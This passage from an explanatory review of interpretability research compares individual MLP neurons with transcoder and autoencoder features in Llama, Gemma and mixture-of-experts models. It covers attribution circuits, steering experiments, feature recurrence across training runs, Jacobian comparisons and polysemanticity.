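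Their replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. It treats some parts of the model as constants while computing the gradient, including the attention proportions and the factor that rescales the residual stream. In a gated neuron, it also freezes s, the number between 0 and 1 by which SiLU multiplies the gate reading, so the activation becomes

a = s g u.

Multiplying each reading by its derivative gives g × su for the gate and u × sg for the up reading. Both equal a, so the neuron's inputs get a total credit of 2a. When g = u = 3, the activation is 8.6 but the total credit is 17.1. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. Without this correction, the credit would double at each gated layer along a path, reaching 32 times its proper size after five layers.

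With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is roughly as few units as with autoencoder features. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. The approximations affect only the ranking, since Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model. Measuring activations brought the same improvement in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons performed nearly as well as autoencoder features.

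But a circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and also selected the connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

The neurons also vary in how easy they are to interpret. In a larger circuit of 500 neurons, one in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. The highest-ranked neuron at the word before the verb, in layer 30, is harder to interpret because it has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron's negative activations mark plural subjects in English, but the automatic description of its positive activations mentions "podem", a Portuguese verb form. These results support the view that neurons are a compact set of units, but not that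 they are easy to interpret.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same method found clearer neurons on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had previously traced such a question through one of their own models using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. They found separate features for the intermediate step, Texas, and for the answer, Austin.

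Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a large estimated effect on this question. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what one responds to or promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
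| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in sentences about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, as we would expect if those neurons determine which state later layers use.

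Scaling the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group (number 8079 in layer 23) could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

Steering is much better evidence here than the descriptions. The researchers chose neurons whose descriptions made sense and already knew the steps they were looking for, so it isn't surprising that the groups match those steps. Many of the other 234 neurons may be harder to explain. Even in the chosen set, the description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston.

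### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Neurons and features might give similar circuits because many of the features are neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of neurons and features directly, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They again counted each neuron as two detectors, one for each sign of its activation. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single detector. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

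They measured how common these features are two thirds of the way through each model. Neuron features accounted for 38–83% of all feature activations, though usually for a much smaller share of the dictionary. The results for four Gemma 3 models, all with a dictionary of 262,000 features, were:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
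| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two columns differ because neuron features are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. Early layers of Gemma 3 4B have almost no neuron features.

Learned features that copy neurons also appear in circuits that researchers had studied by other means. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that copy the 28 addition neurons were the only ones with a strong effect on addition. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

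A neuron feature doesn't copy its neuron exactly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, these features were active only about a third as often as the neurons they copied, in a subset of the same contexts. Each feature behaves much like its neuron with a higher threshold. This may partly explain why features get clearer descriptions, since a higher threshold removes the weaker activations, which are often the hardest to explain.

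### Do different training runs find the same features?

If a transcoder discovers units that the original model uses, training it again from a different random starting point should discover them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features with closely matching input and output vectors in both. Their counts give these shares:

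| Dictionary size | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur | Recurring features that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 48% |

Neuron features nearly always recur, and other features rarely do. Even the largest dictionary had only about 22,000 recurring features, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron detectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that making transcoders larger won't reveal many more stable features. This seems slightly too strong, because the number of recurring features that copy no neuron rose from about 2,200 to 11,500 as the dictionaries grew.

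A feature that does not recur can still describe something real. For example, two transcoders might divide a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a curve, at different points. Their features would not match one to one, even if both sets described the angle correctly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test for this.

In one type of transcoder, features that copied a neuron ended training with a cosine of about zero to their random starting directions. The other features had a median cosine of 0.48, so many of them still partly reflected their starting directions. In a second type, most active features moved far from where they started, whether or not they copied a neuron.

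The starting point also affects how many features copy neurons. When the researchers started each feature near a neuron's input direction, 92% ended with a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Both starts reached the same loss, but training was faster from the neuron directions. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer about equally well with very different sets of features, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that its features are the right units.

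### Matching the output or matching the behaviour

Transcoders have a clearer advantage in reconstruction. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is zero for a perfect copy of the layer's output and one for always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128 detectors per token. In Gemma 3 4B, this gave a value above one, which is worse than predicting the average.

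They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The reconstruction was still worse than a transcoder's, but the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original ones. The same pattern appeared in other models.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Approximating the output as (3, 0) gives a squared error of 1 but loses the number that later layers use, while approximating it as (1, 1) gives a squared error of 4 but doesn't affect them. Training a transcoder on squared error would favor (3, 0).

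The comparison of predictions is somewhat biased towards neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence and describe no similar tuning for the transcoders. The result shows that a small set of strongly active neurons retains most of the information the model needs, but transcoders might do as well if trained for the same goal. In attribution graphs, which trace how units contribute to one prediction, some of the Gemma transcoders already scored higher than neurons at the same number of active units.

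Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, the matrices of how fast each output changes as each input changes. Suppose a layer computes 2x1 and a transcoder computes x1 + x2. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the training text, both give the same output on that text. But the layer's rates of change are (2, 0) and the transcoder's are (1, 1), so their outputs would differ if x1 changed alone. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.71.

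On Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's. Neuron features alone gave the same value, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma models, keeping only the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a transcoder.

This result follows partly from the definition, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron is bound to match some of it. But a feature that combined several neurons in the way the layer does would match too, and the features that don't copy a neuron contributed very little. This is good evidence that those features do not describe how the layer responds to small changes, though larger interventions could give a different result.

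### Strong activations and typical ones

Relying on strong activations raises the same problem as in the previous section, because a neuron can look clear at its peak and confusing elsewhere. To measure this, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another. The model had to decide which unit a new passage belonged to, so guessing would be right half the time.

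Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but their accuracy fell noticeably more than the features' did when the passages came from ten equal groups covering the whole range of recorded activations. A neuron's strong activations are much easier to explain than everything that activates it. This helps reconcile the newer results with those of Bricken and colleagues, whose rater also saw passages from the whole range.

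The test measures whether two units can be told apart, which is easier than describing either one. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would be easy to distinguish from one that responds to tax law. Neurons could therefore do well on the test even if each has several meanings.

Transcoders also keep an advantage in early layers for narrow concepts such as two-word phrases. On 113 broader tasks, including recognising sentiment, programming languages and toxic text, the best single neuron matched or outperformed the best transcoder feature in all eight models. For Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for features. But as the phrase tests showed, a neuron can separate two sets of examples without being dedicated to the property that distinguishes them.

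### Concepts made of a few neurons

Some concepts seem to match small combinations of neurons better than single neurons or an entirely new set of units. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, none of which responds only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. When such a feature was active, the activations of one of its neurons formed a group clearly separate from that neuron's unrelated activations.

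This suggests a compromise in which neurons remain the basic parts but representing a concept often takes several of them. The neurons in each community after "an" also work together, but they all push towards the same kind of word, whereas the "red" neurons have other meanings that the combination helps to exclude. In 2025, Shafran, Geiger and Geva proposed a related method that factorises MLP activations into a smaller number of patterns across neurons. Arora and colleagues consider it compatible with their neuron circuits.

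The evidence for this compromise is thin. The "red" study covers one simple prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call it preliminary. They also found that a standard clustering method can divide a neuron's activations into coherent groups, but these groups didn't match the features that transcoders learned. It is also unclear how large the groups of neurons usually are. The Arabic feature in the small Anthropic model had sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, which is too many to understand one by one.

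### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Most of these comparisons use dense models, in which every neuron in a layer processes every token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons are less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few experts.

Researchers trained sparse probes on 12 models to recognise 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and LaTeX code. Probes on mixture-of-experts models did better than those on dense models with a similar number of parameters active per token, especially when each probe could use only one neuron. Probes on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, also outperformed those on the dense OLMo-7B, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage. Single-neuron probes did best on models that send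 each token to a small share of their experts, around 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 25% in Mixtral-8x7B.

However, the probes received only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert. Suppose 2,500 test tokens have a certain property, 500 of them reach one expert, and a neuron in that expert fires on 480 of those. Its recall in the test is 96%, but it detects only 19% of all the tokens with that property. Herbst and colleagues also used the best layer and the best expert for each concept, so a model with many experts had many more chances to do well.

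The filtering is partly justified, because a neuron can't respond to tokens that never reach it. But as with the phrase neurons, a successful probe doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. The finding that neurons in experts are less polysemantic is plausible, and the phrase results for Gemma 4 also suggest it. However, rating these neurons across their whole activation range would test it more directly.

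Bricken and colleagues had earlier given up on using sparse activations to make neurons interpretable. In their experiments, neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explained this with an example network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but can only narrow the next token to three options otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network can always narrow the next token to two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron.

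With four neurons, each could detect one feature and the loss would be zero. The incentive depends on how many neurons the network has relative to the number of distinctions it needs to make. Mixture-of-experts models may have clearer neurons partly because they can add neurons without running all of them on every token.
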